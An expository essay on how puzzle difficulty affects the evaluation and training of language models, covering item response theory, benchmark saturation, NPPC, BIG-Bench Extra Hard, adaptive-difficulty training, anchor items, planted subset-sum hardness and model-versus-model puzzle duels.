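The main argument for harder puzzles comes from *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests. It models the chance of success from the solver's ability, θ, and the puzzle's difficulty, *b*. In the simplest version, the chance is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − *b*))).

A solver whose ability equals a puzzle's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one more unit of ability raises its success rate to 73%. But for a solver that already succeeds 98% of the time, one more unit raises the rate only to 99.3%, a difference that is easy to miss in a short test.

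Statisticians measure how much a result reveals about θ by its *Fisher information*, which is the squared slope of this curve divided by the variance of the result. A result is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Differentiating the formula shows that the slope is also *p*(1 − *p*). The information from one puzzle is therefore

[*p*(1 − *p*)]² / [*p*(1 − *p*)] = *p*(1 − *p*).

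The information from independent puzzles adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total. The last column of the table gives the number of puzzles needed for a standard error of 0.2 units.

| Chance of success | Information per puzzle | Puzzles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 156 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 98% | 0.0196 | 1,276 |
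| 99.9% | 0.001 | 25,000 |

An evaluator needs about 13 times as many puzzles when the solver's success rate is 98% as when it is 50%. The same is true at 2%, which is a reason to match the puzzles' difficulty to the solver rather than make them as hard as possible.

A generator can easily produce 13 times as many puzzles, but running the solver on them costs money. Running OpenAI's o3-mini on NPPC, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, cost $522. Thirteen times as many puzzles of the same length would have cost about $6,800.

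Adding puzzles also doesn't correct faults in the test. Suppose one solver truly fails on 2% of puzzles and another on 0.5%, a fourfold difference. If the checker wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers, their measured failure rates are about 3% and 1.5%, a twofold difference, no matter how many puzzles they attempt.

The formula assumes that a single ability decides success and that all puzzles depend on it equally. If every solver guesses at random on a yes-or-no puzzle, for example, the pass rate is 50%, but the results provide no information about the solvers' ability.

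### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 widely used text benchmarks. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get *R*, and used e^(−*R*²) as a saturation index. An index near 1 means the top five models are practically tied. The index was at least 0.7 in 29 of the benchmarks, meaning the gap was less than about 0.6 standard errors.

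That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the error. They replaced the number of questions with its square root to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, so a test with 1,000 questions counts as if it had about 32. If the best model scores 95% on such a test and the fifth scores 93%, the index is about 0.89, or "high" saturation. With the real number of questions, it would be about 0.03, or "low". When they checked the effect of this change, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking changed little. The index also counts tests on which the top models are tied at a low score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation.

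Generating questions from templates does not seem to protect a benchmark from saturation. The 14 templated benchmarks did not differ significantly in saturation from the other 46. Keeping the questions private also made no detectable difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because a larger test has a smaller standard error, which gives it a lower saturation index for the same gap.

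### A benchmark designed to keep scaling

Yang and colleagues designed NPPC to avoid saturation altogether. It covers 25 NP-complete problems, 12 of them "core" problems such as 3-SAT and the travelling salesman problem. The other 13 include subset-sum. They call a benchmark "ever-scaling" if it meets four requirements:

- **Complexity:** the generator can always produce harder instances.
- **Instances:** it can produce any number of new instances at the same level.
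- **Oversight:** a program can check answers quickly, even for the hardest instances.
- **Coverage:** the problems represent real tasks, such as planning delivery routes, and not only puzzles.

NP-complete problems satisfy the first three requirements well, but it is harder to show that they satisfy the fourth. A delivery company may have to solve a travelling salesman problem, but its map doesn't look like a random one.

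In 2025, Yang and colleagues tested ten models on the core problems at ten difficulty levels, with 90 instances per level. On 3-SAT, most of the larger models fell from at least 80% at the lowest level to nearly zero at the highest. DeepSeek-R1 declined most slowly but still ended at 15% or less. Scores fell to about 10% or lower on nearly every problem. The main exception was finding a short string that contains several given strings, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored above 50% at level 10.

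These low scores show that the best models of the time were still far from the benchmark's maximum score. But the top level isn't good for measuring models, since a puzzle with a 10% pass rate yields only about a third as much information as one with a 50% pass rate. Most of the difference between models' scores came from the lower levels. Averaged over all levels, the scores ranged from 14% for GPT-4o-mini to 62% for DeepSeek-R1.

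Yang and colleagues also compared NPPC with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found a correlation of 0.80 between the models' scores on the two. They take this as evidence that NPPC measures complex reasoning, but the evidence is weak because the models ranged from small and cheap to the strongest then available, and such a group would rank similarly on most hard tests.

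The published NPPC scores stop at models from early 2025. Yang and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for a later update. The closest results for 2026 models come from Sayeedi and colleagues, whose benchmark asks for a program and shares several problems with NPPC. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78.4% of the problem statements about matching in triples, 76.9% about satisfying clauses, 75.4% about linked or unlinked points, and 46.4% about exact covers. These figures aren't directly comparable with NPPC's, because the models in the NPPC tests had to answer in text. But they make it unlikely that a current model with a code interpreter would score below 10% on NPPC's existing levels. To keep scores that low, NPPC's designers would probably have to use larger or better-chosen instances.

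### Did the models' failures define the levels?

To set the levels, Yang and colleagues first chose sizes by hand, such as the number of variables and clauses in 3-SAT. They then ran language models on the candidates, ordered similar settings by score, and chose a range from above 90% success at level 1 to below 10% at level 10. This looks circular, because scores are bound to fall from level to level if the designers arranged the levels by score.

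They reply that the scores don't define difficulty. A formula with 100 variables and 100 clauses is plainly harder than one with five of each, they argue, and the scores are only needed to rank close cases, such as four variables and five clauses against five variables and four clauses. They also reject using conventional solvers to measure difficulty, because the instances that are hard for a solver can differ from those that are hard for a language model.

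This example is weaker than it looks. Both formulas have one clause per variable, far below the 3-SAT threshold of about 4.27, and a simple program solves either almost instantly. The larger formula takes longer to read and answer but requires hardly any more search.

Still, the reply is good enough for ranking models, because every model faces the same instances and relabelling the levels wouldn't change which model solves more of them. The circularity matters more when Yang and colleagues cite the steady decline in scores as proof that the instances are truly difficult, or present scores below 10% as a finding, because the calibration was partly designed to produce both results. A better test would order the levels using one group of models and check whether the order holds for models outside that group.

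### Replacing the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard

A designer can also replace saturated tasks with new ones. BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 reasoning tasks, was a standard test of general reasoning until the best models passed 90%. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) attribute these scores partly to the design of the tasks. Eight tasks had only two possible answers, and another five had at most five. Some had shortcuts. In a task about recognising shapes from drawing commands, for example, the answer was "triangle" whenever there were three commands to draw a line. The questions were also short and needed few steps.

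Kazemi and colleagues wrote a harder counterpart for each task and revised it until two reference models from Google both scored below 70%. Making a task longer didn't always make it harder. In one of the old tasks, models evaluate logical expressions such as "(not True) or False". A reference model did just as well on much longer expressions, because it treated them as Python code. The researchers then replaced some of the "True" and "False" entries with statements such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which Python can't evaluate.

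On the new benchmark, o3-mini averaged 54.2%, and the best model without extended reasoning averaged 23.9%. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing tasks on which two particular models do poorly biases the benchmark towards those models' weaknesses. However, the tasks were also hard for other models, and even o3-mini exceeded 70% on only five of the 23.

The new tasks didn't stay hard for long. In 2026 Google's open model Gemma 4 31B scored 74.4%, compared with 19.3% for Gemma 3 27B. Replacing the tasks also meant that new scores couldn't be compared directly with earlier ones. If a model scores 90% on the old tasks and 54% on the new ones, the two figures alone don't show how much harder the new tasks are.

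### Training stalls on puzzles that are too easy

The case for raising difficulty is most direct in training. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts each puzzle several times, and training makes the better-than-average attempts more likely. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that puzzle. With eight independent attempts, the chance of a mixed result is

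1 − *p*^8 − (1 − *p*)^8,

which is 99% at a pass rate of 50%, 57% at 90% and 15% at 98%. Some training programs discard puzzles without mixed results and draw new ones. At a pass rate of 98%, such a program would need almost seven puzzles to find one it can use.

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) presents 400 puzzle generators that adjust their difficulty to the model during training. Each starts at its easiest level. When the model gets at least 90% of its attempts right at the current top level, the generator adds a harder one. It eventually drops the easiest levels so that they don't take up too much of the training. The difficulty has no upper limit. In most cases a larger puzzle contains the smaller ones, so a model that can sort 11 numbers should also be able to sort 10.

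The researchers compared this adaptive scheme with fixed difficulty ranges by training a 7-billion-parameter model to sort lists and multiply numbers. With only the two easiest levels, the share of puzzles with mixed results eventually fell to zero and learning stopped. With levels from 0 to 100, most puzzles were too hard and learning was slow. A range from 0 to 20 did about as well as the adaptive scheme on some measures, but it had the advantage of matching the test's range.

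A designer could look for a good fixed difficulty range by trial and error, but this would be hard to do for hundreds of generators. When Zeng and colleagues trained models on 256 generators together, the top difficulty level reached after 400 steps varied from 0 to 12 across generators. A fixed range of 0 to 20 covered all those levels, yet all four models they tested learned less from it than from the adaptive scheme.

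The main result came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already stopped improving on its original training problems. Training it on all 400 generators raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points in about 1,100 hours of processor time, while continuing with the original problems raised it by 0.49 points in 3,600 hours. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptive difficulty, because the puzzles were also new and more varied. The comparisons with fixed difficulty ranges are better evidence for adapting the difficulty, though only for small models.

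Even here, Zeng and colleagues compared training methods on a fixed test of 2,500 problems, drawn from 50 generators they had kept out of training. If the test had become harder along with the training, they couldn't have measured how much each model had improved.

### What fixed puzzles can still measure

The information argument applies when an evaluator wants to place solvers on a scale of ability. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a solver is good enough for a particular job needs its pass rate on puzzles that resemble the job. A high pass rate is easier to measure precisely than one near 50%. With 1,000 puzzles, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points at a pass rate of 50% and 0.4 points at 98%.

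Puzzles also don't need to get harder to measure a solver's reliability. If a solver makes no mistakes on 3,000 fresh puzzles, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.1% of puzzles of that kind. Harder puzzles wouldn't show this, because a solver that gets half of them right may or may not make occasional careless mistakes on easy ones. Repeating the test at the same difficulty also shows whether a new version of a model has lost an ability the old version had.

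Akhtar and colleagues agree that saturation can be good news. If a test is valid, scores near its ceiling may mean that models have mastered the task.

There are two good reasons to add harder puzzles, though neither is a good reason to drop the old ones. First, few people need a model to solve subset-sum with ten numbers, so near-perfect reliability on it is valuable only if it predicts reliability on other tasks. Second, a laboratory choosing between two strong models learns little from a test that both pass.

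### Scoring cost or repeated success

When accuracy no longer separates solvers, evaluators can compare their token use and running costs. On NPPC, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini had similar average scores, 49% and 51%, but o3-mini wrote about ten times as many tokens and cost nearly twice as much to run. DeepSeek-V3 scored 33% for about $27, while o1-mini scored 34% for $189.

Cost is also an imperfect measure, because prices can change without any change in the model, and a token takes more computation in some models than in others. A solver that gives up early also costs less, so comparing costs is fair only between solvers with similar accuracy. Time has the further drawback of depending on how busy the provider's computers are.

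Requiring a streak of correct answers makes small differences between solvers look larger. A solver with a 98% pass rate gets 20 puzzles in a row right about 67% of the time, and one with a 99.5% pass rate does so about 90% of the time. But each streak uses 20 puzzles, so 1,000 puzzles per solver yield only 50 streaks. The gap is about three standard errors whether the evaluator compares those 50 streaks or the 1,000 single answers. Streaks are useful if the job requires 20 successes in a row, but they don't reduce the number of puzzles needed to tell the solvers apart.

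### Larger puzzles may only be more tedious

Making puzzles larger can also change what they measure, for instance by testing endurance more than reasoning. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) deliberately generated tasks like this, such as counting words, evaluating logical formulas and planning a trip between cities, which are simple for a person but become tedious as their parameters increase.

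With five attempts at each problem, OpenAI's o1 could almost always count how often each of six words appeared in a paragraph. It succeeded less than 40% of the time when it had to count three or more words in passages over ten times as long. When it had to choose which of four sets of true-or-false values made a formula true, its accuracy fell from 100% on formulas nested up to four levels deep to 35% on those up to 12 levels deep, where guessing would give 25%.

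Malek and colleagues found that the models failed for several reasons, including slips in single steps, overlooked information and guessing instead of calculating. These failures are fair evidence that the models couldn't be trusted with long, careful work unaided, but much weaker evidence that they didn't understand counting or logic, which the small versions of the puzzles already tested.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

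In the same study, Malek and colleagues also made 97 well-known puzzles easier by changing a few words or numbers in each so that the answer became obvious. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, because each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts changes by either 0 or 3. For all the chameleons to match, two counts must reach zero, so their difference must start as a multiple of 3, and no two of the starting counts differ by a multiple of 3. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

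Every model did worse on the edited puzzles. The table shows six of the ten.

| Model | Famous puzzles | Trivial versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

The researchers tested whether memory of the originals was responsible by rewriting 64 of the trivial versions with a new setting but the same logic. For example, they turned the chameleons into football fans. All nine models in this test improved, with GPT-4o rising from 33% to 52% and o1 from 50% to 59%. So the familiar wording misleads models, but it doesn't explain every error, since o1 still missed 41% of the questions. Some of these may be less obvious than the researchers intended. On these 64 puzzles, o3 did no worse on the trivial versions (75%) than on the originals (73%).

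Newer models still make this kind of mistake. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested nine models on 30 riddles and edited versions without the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the edited version, he leaves on Monday. The models solved 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the edited ones, while 100 adults solved 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the edited ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest.

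Memorization again affected the results. Given the first 40% of a riddle, some models could continue it almost word for word. The better the models remembered a riddle, the more often they solved it and the more often they failed its edited version.

None of the nine models used extended reasoning in these tests, so the results don't show how well they would do with it. Some of the edited questions are also odd, because asking "How is this possible?" about something ordinary seems to hint at a trick. *BrainBench* (2026) avoids part of this problem by using questions with a practical catch, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Models averaged only 40% on questions of this type, often because their answers ignored the need to bring the car.

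These results support both sides. A fixed set of easy questions exposed weaknesses that harder puzzles had missed, which is a reason to keep such sets. But in item response theory, difficulty depends on how often solvers succeed, so for GPT-4o the trivial versions count as the harder puzzles. The information argument therefore requires only puzzles that the solver sometimes gets wrong, not larger ones. A designer who finds such puzzles by editing famous ones has still made the test harder, and will have to do so again once models can solve the edited versions.

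### Anchor puzzles keep scores comparable

If the difficulty rises, the evaluator needs a way to compare new scores with old ones. The usual solution in educational testing is to include some of the same questions, called *anchors*, in both tests.

Suppose solver A took the old test in 2025 and got 70% of the anchors right. In 2026, solver B gets 88% of the same anchors right and 60% of the new, harder puzzles. In the simplest item response model, the gap between a solver's ability and a puzzle's difficulty is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If the puzzles within each set are about equally hard, the comparison takes three steps:

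1. A is 0.85 units above the anchors and B is 1.99 units above them, so B is 1.14 units more able.
2. B is only 0.41 units above the new puzzles, so they are 1.58 units harder than the anchors.
3. A is therefore about 0.74 units below the new puzzles and would have solved roughly 32% of them.

The evaluator can now estimate that A would have solved about 32% of the new puzzles, compared with B's 60%. With 200 anchors, the estimated difference in ability has a standard error of about 0.27 units. If B had solved 99.9% of the anchors, the estimate would be almost useless, because a single lucky or unlucky answer would change it greatly. The anchors therefore have to be challenging for both solvers. When solvers improve a lot, the evaluator needs a chain of tests, each sharing some puzzles with the next, and the errors add up from test to test.

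Anchors also have to stay secret. If B's training data included them, B would seem more able than it is and the new puzzles would seem harder than they are. A generator reduces this risk because the evaluator can keep the old settings and draw new instances with a new seed. The wording, the checker, the token limit and the rules about tools also have to stay the same. A model can still practise on the generator itself, so anchors from several generators are safer.

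The calculation also assumes that the anchors and the new puzzles test the same ability. The riddle experiment shows that this assumption can fail badly, since the models would rank above the people on real riddles but below them on edited ones. Before linking two tests, the evaluator should give both to several solvers and report separate scores if the solvers' rankings clearly differ.

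## Can a weaker generator challenge a stronger solver?

A program that makes subset-sum puzzles doesn't have to be good at solving them. To make one with 100 numbers of about 30 digits each, it draws the numbers, flips a coin for each, and adds up the numbers whose coins land heads. The sum is the puzzle's target. This takes about 50 additions and no search. A solver that sees only the list and the target has to search for a subset that adds up to the target, and the best methods need many millions of steps. Each extra number requires one more draw and at most one more addition from the generator, but it multiplies the solver's work.

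A generator of this kind can be far weaker than the solver. It is less clear whether a weak generator can produce puzzles that depend on a new idea, because nobody has a simple procedure for producing new ideas.

### Easy to make and hard to undo

Cryptographers call a function *one-way* if a computer can quickly compute its output from its input but can't quickly find any input that produces a typical output. In planted subset-sum, the input is a list and a set of coin flips, and the output is the list and a target. To undo the function, a solver has to find a subset that reaches the target, but not necessarily the planted one.

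Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. People trust particular candidates because many researchers have tried to invert them and failed. In *Efficient Cryptographic Schemes Provably as Secure as Subset Sum*, Impagliazzo and Naor (1996) built two cryptographic tools on the assumption that subset-sum is hard to invert at suitable sizes.

One tool is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that no fast program can tell from a random string. The coin flips are the short string. The target is the longer one if the numbers on the list have more binary digits than the list has numbers, and if the program keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a power of 2. If the assumption holds, a fast solver can't even tell a planted target from a random one.

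The other tool is a hash function, which turns a long string into a shorter one. Here the list has more numbers than each number has binary digits, so many subsets share each sum. Steinfeld, Pieprzyk and Wang (2006) describe the result as a *universal one-way* hash function, meaning that an opponent who picks a subset before seeing the list can't then find another subset with the same sum. A puzzle with many solutions can therefore still be hard. With 200 numbers of 100 binary digits each, about 10^29 subsets add up to a mid-range target, but they are only one in 10^31 of all subsets, so random guessing will almost never find one.

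Multiplying primes is the best-known candidate for a one-way function. Anyone can work out that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding the factors of 8,051 by trial division takes much longer. This number has a shortcut, though, because its two prime factors are close together. It is 49 less than 8,100, so it equals 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). A generator should therefore reject pairs of primes that are too close, just as a subset-sum generator rejects degenerate lists.

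### A teacher who wants to stump Gauss

In a well-known story, a schoolteacher tells a class to add the numbers from 1 to 100, and the young Carl Friedrich Gauss finds the answer, 5,050, almost at once. Impagliazzo (1995) invents a sequel in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*. The teacher, Professor Grouse, wants revenge and looks for a problem that Gauss can't solve but that Grouse can later answer in front of the class.

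The class must be able to check the answer, so Grouse's problems belong to NP. His chances of success depend on open questions about computation, and Impagliazzo describes five possibilities, which he calls worlds.

| World | What is true there | What Grouse can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Every problem in NP has a fast method | Nothing, because Gauss can turn the method of checking an answer into a method of finding it |
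| Heuristica | Hard instances exist, but fast generators almost always produce easy ones | Spend perhaps a week finding a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day |
| Pessiland | Fast generators can produce hard instances, but one-way functions don't exist | Stump Gauss, but without knowing the answer either |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but strangers can't agree on a secret in public | Set hard problems and present the answers |
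| Cryptomania | Strangers can agree on a secret while others listen | Agree on a problem with a favourite pupil in front of Gauss, who still can't solve it |

Planted puzzles can be hard only in Minicrypt or Cryptomania. They fail in Pessiland because it has no one-way functions. A generator is a function that turns random bits into a puzzle, and without one-way functions, a solver with the generator's code can work backwards from nearly any puzzle to random bits that would have produced it. It can then run the generator on those bits and read off the solution. This applies to every generator that stores an answer, however it plants that answer.

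A setter in Pessiland could still publish random puzzles and check any solutions that came back. But if nobody solved a puzzle, the setter wouldn't know whether it was hard or impossible.

In Heuristica, the setter has to work almost as hard as the solver. Impagliazzo considers a case where solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and each solution suggests the next problem. The total effort then triples with each problem, and after ten problems it is 59,049 times the effort of thinking up the first. The later problems are hard, but the setter has to solve all the earlier ones to reach them.

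Impagliazzo considered Cryptomania closest to the real world, because nobody knew how to break the standard public-key codes. All five descriptions are about how effort grows as problems get larger, so a particular 20-number puzzle can be easy even in Cryptomania.

### Using a solver against itself

A setter can also aim at one particular solver. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case*, prove that this is possible whenever NP-complete problems have no fast method that always works. Suppose a fast program, *B*, says whether a logical formula has a solution. Because no fast program is always right, *B* must make mistakes. The setter finds one in three steps:

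1. **Build a program that looks for solutions.** This program, *S*, asks *B* whether the formula has a solution. If *B* answers "yes", *S* tries both values of the first variable, asks *B* about the two resulting formulas, and keeps a value for which the answer is "yes". It then moves on to the next variable. If *B* answers "yes" to a formula but "no" to both of its successors, at least one of the three answers is wrong.
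2. **Write a formula about *S*.** The new formula, *F*, has a solution exactly when there is a solvable formula of a chosen length that *S* fails to solve. A solution of *F* spells out the missed formula, its solution and the steps of *S*'s failed attempt.
3. **Run *S* on *F*.** If *B* says that *F* has no solution, *F* itself is the mistake. If *B* gives three conflicting answers, one of them is the mistake. If *S* solves *F*, the solution contains a formula that *S* can't solve. Running *S* on that formula then produces either a wrong "no" or another set of conflicting answers.

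Conflicting answers are easy to recognise. The formula "(*x* or *y*) and (not *x* or not *y*)" has a solution. Setting *x* to true leaves "not *y*", and setting it to false leaves "*y*". A program that reports a solution for the whole formula but none for either of the two simpler ones must be wrong at least once.

The procedure ends with at most three formulas, and *B* is wrong about at least one of them. If *B* can solve *F*, its solution reveals a formula that *B* gets wrong, so the setter doesn't need a better method than *B*. For any fast solver that makes no random choices, a fast generator can therefore produce formulas on which the solver errs about one time in six, at infinitely many lengths. For solvers that do make random choices, Gutfreund and colleagues prove an error rate of at least 3%. *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper*, by Vereshchagin, raises the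 guaranteed rate to almost one third.

The theorem is much less useful to a puzzle designer than it sounds:

- **It needs the solver's code.** The formula *F* describes the solver's computation in detail, so an outsider can't write it for a closed model. An open model with 10 billion parameters performs about 20 billion arithmetic operations for each token, and *F* would have to encode all of them.
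- **It needs more time than the solver.** If the solver takes *n*^*a* steps on a formula of length *n*, the setter may take *n*^(*da*²), where *d* is a constant. The setter can have a worse method, but it needs a faster computer or more patience.
- **It may fail at the length the designer wants.** The proof guarantees success at infinitely many lengths without saying which.
- **It doesn't supply the answer.** The setter may not know which of the three formulas the solver gets wrong, or whether that formula has a solution.

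Grouse could not use such a formula to humiliate Gauss without also knowing its solution. Gutfreund and colleagues therefore asked for a "dream-breaker", a procedure that outputs both a formula the solver fails on and its solution. They pointed out that one-way functions would provide one, since the setter could plant solutions and see which puzzles the solver missed. They left open whether worst-case hardness alone is enough. Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan showed in *Hard Instances for Satisfiability and Quasi-One-Way Functions* (2010) that it is, as long as the hardness also holds for methods that make random choices.

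The three formulas also defeat only the solver they were made for. Gutfreund and colleagues describe a different generator that causes errors in every fast solver. It picks a program at random from a short list, runs it for a limited time, and uses its output as the formula. The list slowly grows with the length of the formulas, so it eventually includes a program that defeats any given solver. However, this generator takes slightly more time than any fast program, and the solver's guaranteed error rate shrinks towards zero as the list grows.

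### Models that set puzzles for one another

None of these results covers puzzles that are hard because they need an unfamiliar idea. Italian mathematicians in the sixteenth century fought public duels with such problems. Niccolò Tartaglia won a duel against Antonio Maria Fior because he had found a general solution to cubic equations, which no one had yet published. *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) revives this format for language models.

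Each puzzle is a Python checking function like those of Schuster and colleagues. A duel has 14 rounds, and the two models take turns as setter and solver. The setter works in a private scratchpad and submits a puzzle with its own solution. If that solution fails, the opponent scores a point. If it works, the opponent tries the puzzle. The setter scores a point if the opponent fails, and the round is a draw if the opponent succeeds. Both models see the earlier puzzles and results, so a setter can adjust the difficulty.

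Henniger and Poesia ran 918 duels between 18 models for about $2,400. They rated the models with Elo, the system used in chess, in which only the differences between ratings matter. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Elo rating | Opponents' valid puzzles solved | Rounds won as setter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1746 | 98.9% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1445 | 97.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1337 | 88.2% | 28.7% |
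| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1311 | 85.7% | 33.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1238 | 88.5% | 13.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1000 | 69.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.5, low effort | 739 | 89.3% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o | 135 | 20.8% | 0.1% |

Only about one in six attempts to set a puzzle stumped the opponent. In 28.2% of attempts, the setter's own solution was wrong, and in another 55.6%, the opponent solved the puzzle. Gemini 3 Flash got its own puzzle wrong 51.2% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was too cautious, and its opponents solved 82% of its puzzles. Common mistakes included arithmetic errors and misunderstandings of how Python treats certain values.

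The setters adapted during a duel. Opponents solved 594 of the 918 puzzles from the first round but only 490 of those from the last. The puzzles seem to have been fair, since for 95% of the valid ones, either the opponent found a solution or the setter found one again without its notes.

Weak setters almost never troubled the strongest solver. GPT-5.4 lost only about five of its 714 rounds as solver, and GPT-4o stumped an opponent about once in 714 attempts. Across all the models, setting and solving went together, with a correlation of 0.81. When a model has to make up its own puzzles, then, its ability matters a great deal. (Models that only reword existing problems, as in the project by Sayeedi and colleagues, start with a known answer and so have an easier job.)

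But the duels test more than invention. Cryptography was the most common topic in GPT-5.5's puzzles, at 50.7%, and 48.3% of GPT-5.4's used hashing. Henniger and Poesia gave all the puzzles to three more solvers, which solved 94% of those about manipulating digits but only 45% of those about cryptography. So the best setters often relied on functions that are easy to calculate and hard to undo. Part of their advantage may have come from doing long calculations in the scratchpad without mistakes. A much weaker model with a ten-line program for planting subset-sum solutions could probably have done better as a setter than most of the models in the tournament.

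Henniger and Poesia argue that duels can't become saturated, because a stronger model can always set harder puzzles. This is true of the contest as a whole, but the top models have already nearly saturated the solving half. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 solved nearly the same share of puzzles, and most of the 301-point gap between them comes from setting puzzles. With that gap, GPT-5.4 should score about 85% against GPT-5.5, counting a draw as half a win.

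The ratings also combine solving ability with caution in setting puzzles. GPT-5.5 at low effort solved more puzzles than Claude Haiku 4.5 but had a much lower rating, probably because it lost more rounds by getting its own puzzles wrong. Elo ratings are also relative, so they would stay the same if every model improved equally. Measuring progress over time still requires anchor puzzles.

### Faster subset-sum algorithms in October 2026

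A weak generator keeps its advantage only as long as nobody finds a fast way to undo its work. For decades nobody knew whether any method could solve every subset-sum instance exponentially faster than the 2^(*n*/2) steps of meet-in-the-middle, a question Austrin and colleagues had studied. Two different methods that do so, found independently, appeared in October 2026. One, in an OpenAI paper dated 4 October, takes about 2^(0.49*n*) steps. The other, in Li and Ye's *Subset Sum via Partial Match* (2026), takes 2^((1/2 − 1/450000)*n*).

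In meet-in-the-middle, each solution comes from exactly one pair of partial sums. Li and Ye let the two sides share part of the list, so each solution comes from many pairs. If the solution leaves out a shared number such as 46, one side can still add 46 as long as the other subtracts it. The program needs to find just one of these pairs, so it can keep only the partial sums that leave a chosen remainder after division by a random prime, and a useful pair should still survive. The hard part is rejecting false pairs, in which both sides add the same number or one side subtracts a number the other didn't add. Li and Ye found a way to do this without comparing every pair.

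The practical effect is tiny. For 100 numbers, OpenAI's method reduces 2^50 steps to 2^49, and adding two or three numbers to the list restores the original amount of work. Li and Ye's method saves about 0.015% at that size and would need a list of 450,000 numbers to halve the work. Both formulas leave out factors that could easily outweigh the savings.

Random puzzles were already easier than this. In 2010 Howgrave-Graham and Joux found a method that solves typical instances in about 2^(0.337*n*) steps, or 14 billion for 100 numbers, and Li estimates even fewer, 2^(0.24*n*). By Li's estimate, a puzzle that takes 2^50 steps to solve needs about 208 numbers of 63 digits each, and the generator can make it with about 100 additions.

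Two other papers, which appeared within a week of each other that same month, deal with small numbers. *Subset Sum in Almost-Linear Time* (Jin and Mao, 2026) and *Subset Sum and Integer Programming Feasibility Test in Near-Optimal Time* (Chen, Mao and Zhang, 2026) independently present methods whose running time is the time to read the list plus an amount that grows almost in proportion to the largest number on it. Chen and colleagues designed the main route of their proof themselves and used a GPT model to complete it.

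With numbers up to a million, Pisinger's older method takes about 100 million steps for 100 numbers and 10 billion for 10,000. Under the new bound, going from 100 numbers to 10,000 adds only about 9,900 steps. The bound leaves out factors that may make the new methods slow in practice, but it confirms that a longer list alone does little to stop a solver that can run code.

Jin and Mao also explain why random lists of small numbers are so easy. Almost every total in the middle of the range is reachable, so only totals near the ends need any calculation. In their example, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, some subset reaches every total from 13 to 57, so a solver that answered "yes" to every target in that range would always be right.

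### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its successor

The more famous *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, was disproved later that month. It said that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. More exactly, for some constant *ε* above zero, no algorithm can solve every formula with *n* variables in 2^(*εn*) steps. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that hundreds of other problems can't be solved much faster than they are by known methods.

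OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published another. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, both algorithms take

2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)))

steps, where the O stands for an unknown constant factor. As *n* grows, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of *n*, so it eventually falls below *εn* for any fixed *ε*. But this happens extremely slowly. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent is about 1,050 for 1,000 variables, which is worse than trying all 2^1,000 assignments. For a million variables it is about 967,000, a saving of only 3% in the exponent. The refutation therefore has no direct effect on 3-SAT puzzles of any size that a designer would use.

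It does matter for theory. Jin and Mao's argument that their subset-sum method is nearly the best possible relied on a stronger version of the hypothesis, and it lost that support ten days after the date on their paper.

Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the *Satisfiability Hypothesis*, which Stearns and Hunt published in 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm can solve every formula of length *L* in 2^(*L*^(1 − *ε*)) steps, for any constant *ε* above zero. This rules out an exponent of *L*^0.99, for example, but allows one only slightly smaller than *L*, as in the new algorithms. Brunner and colleagues prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to the same statement about 3-SAT with *L* replaced by the number of variables.

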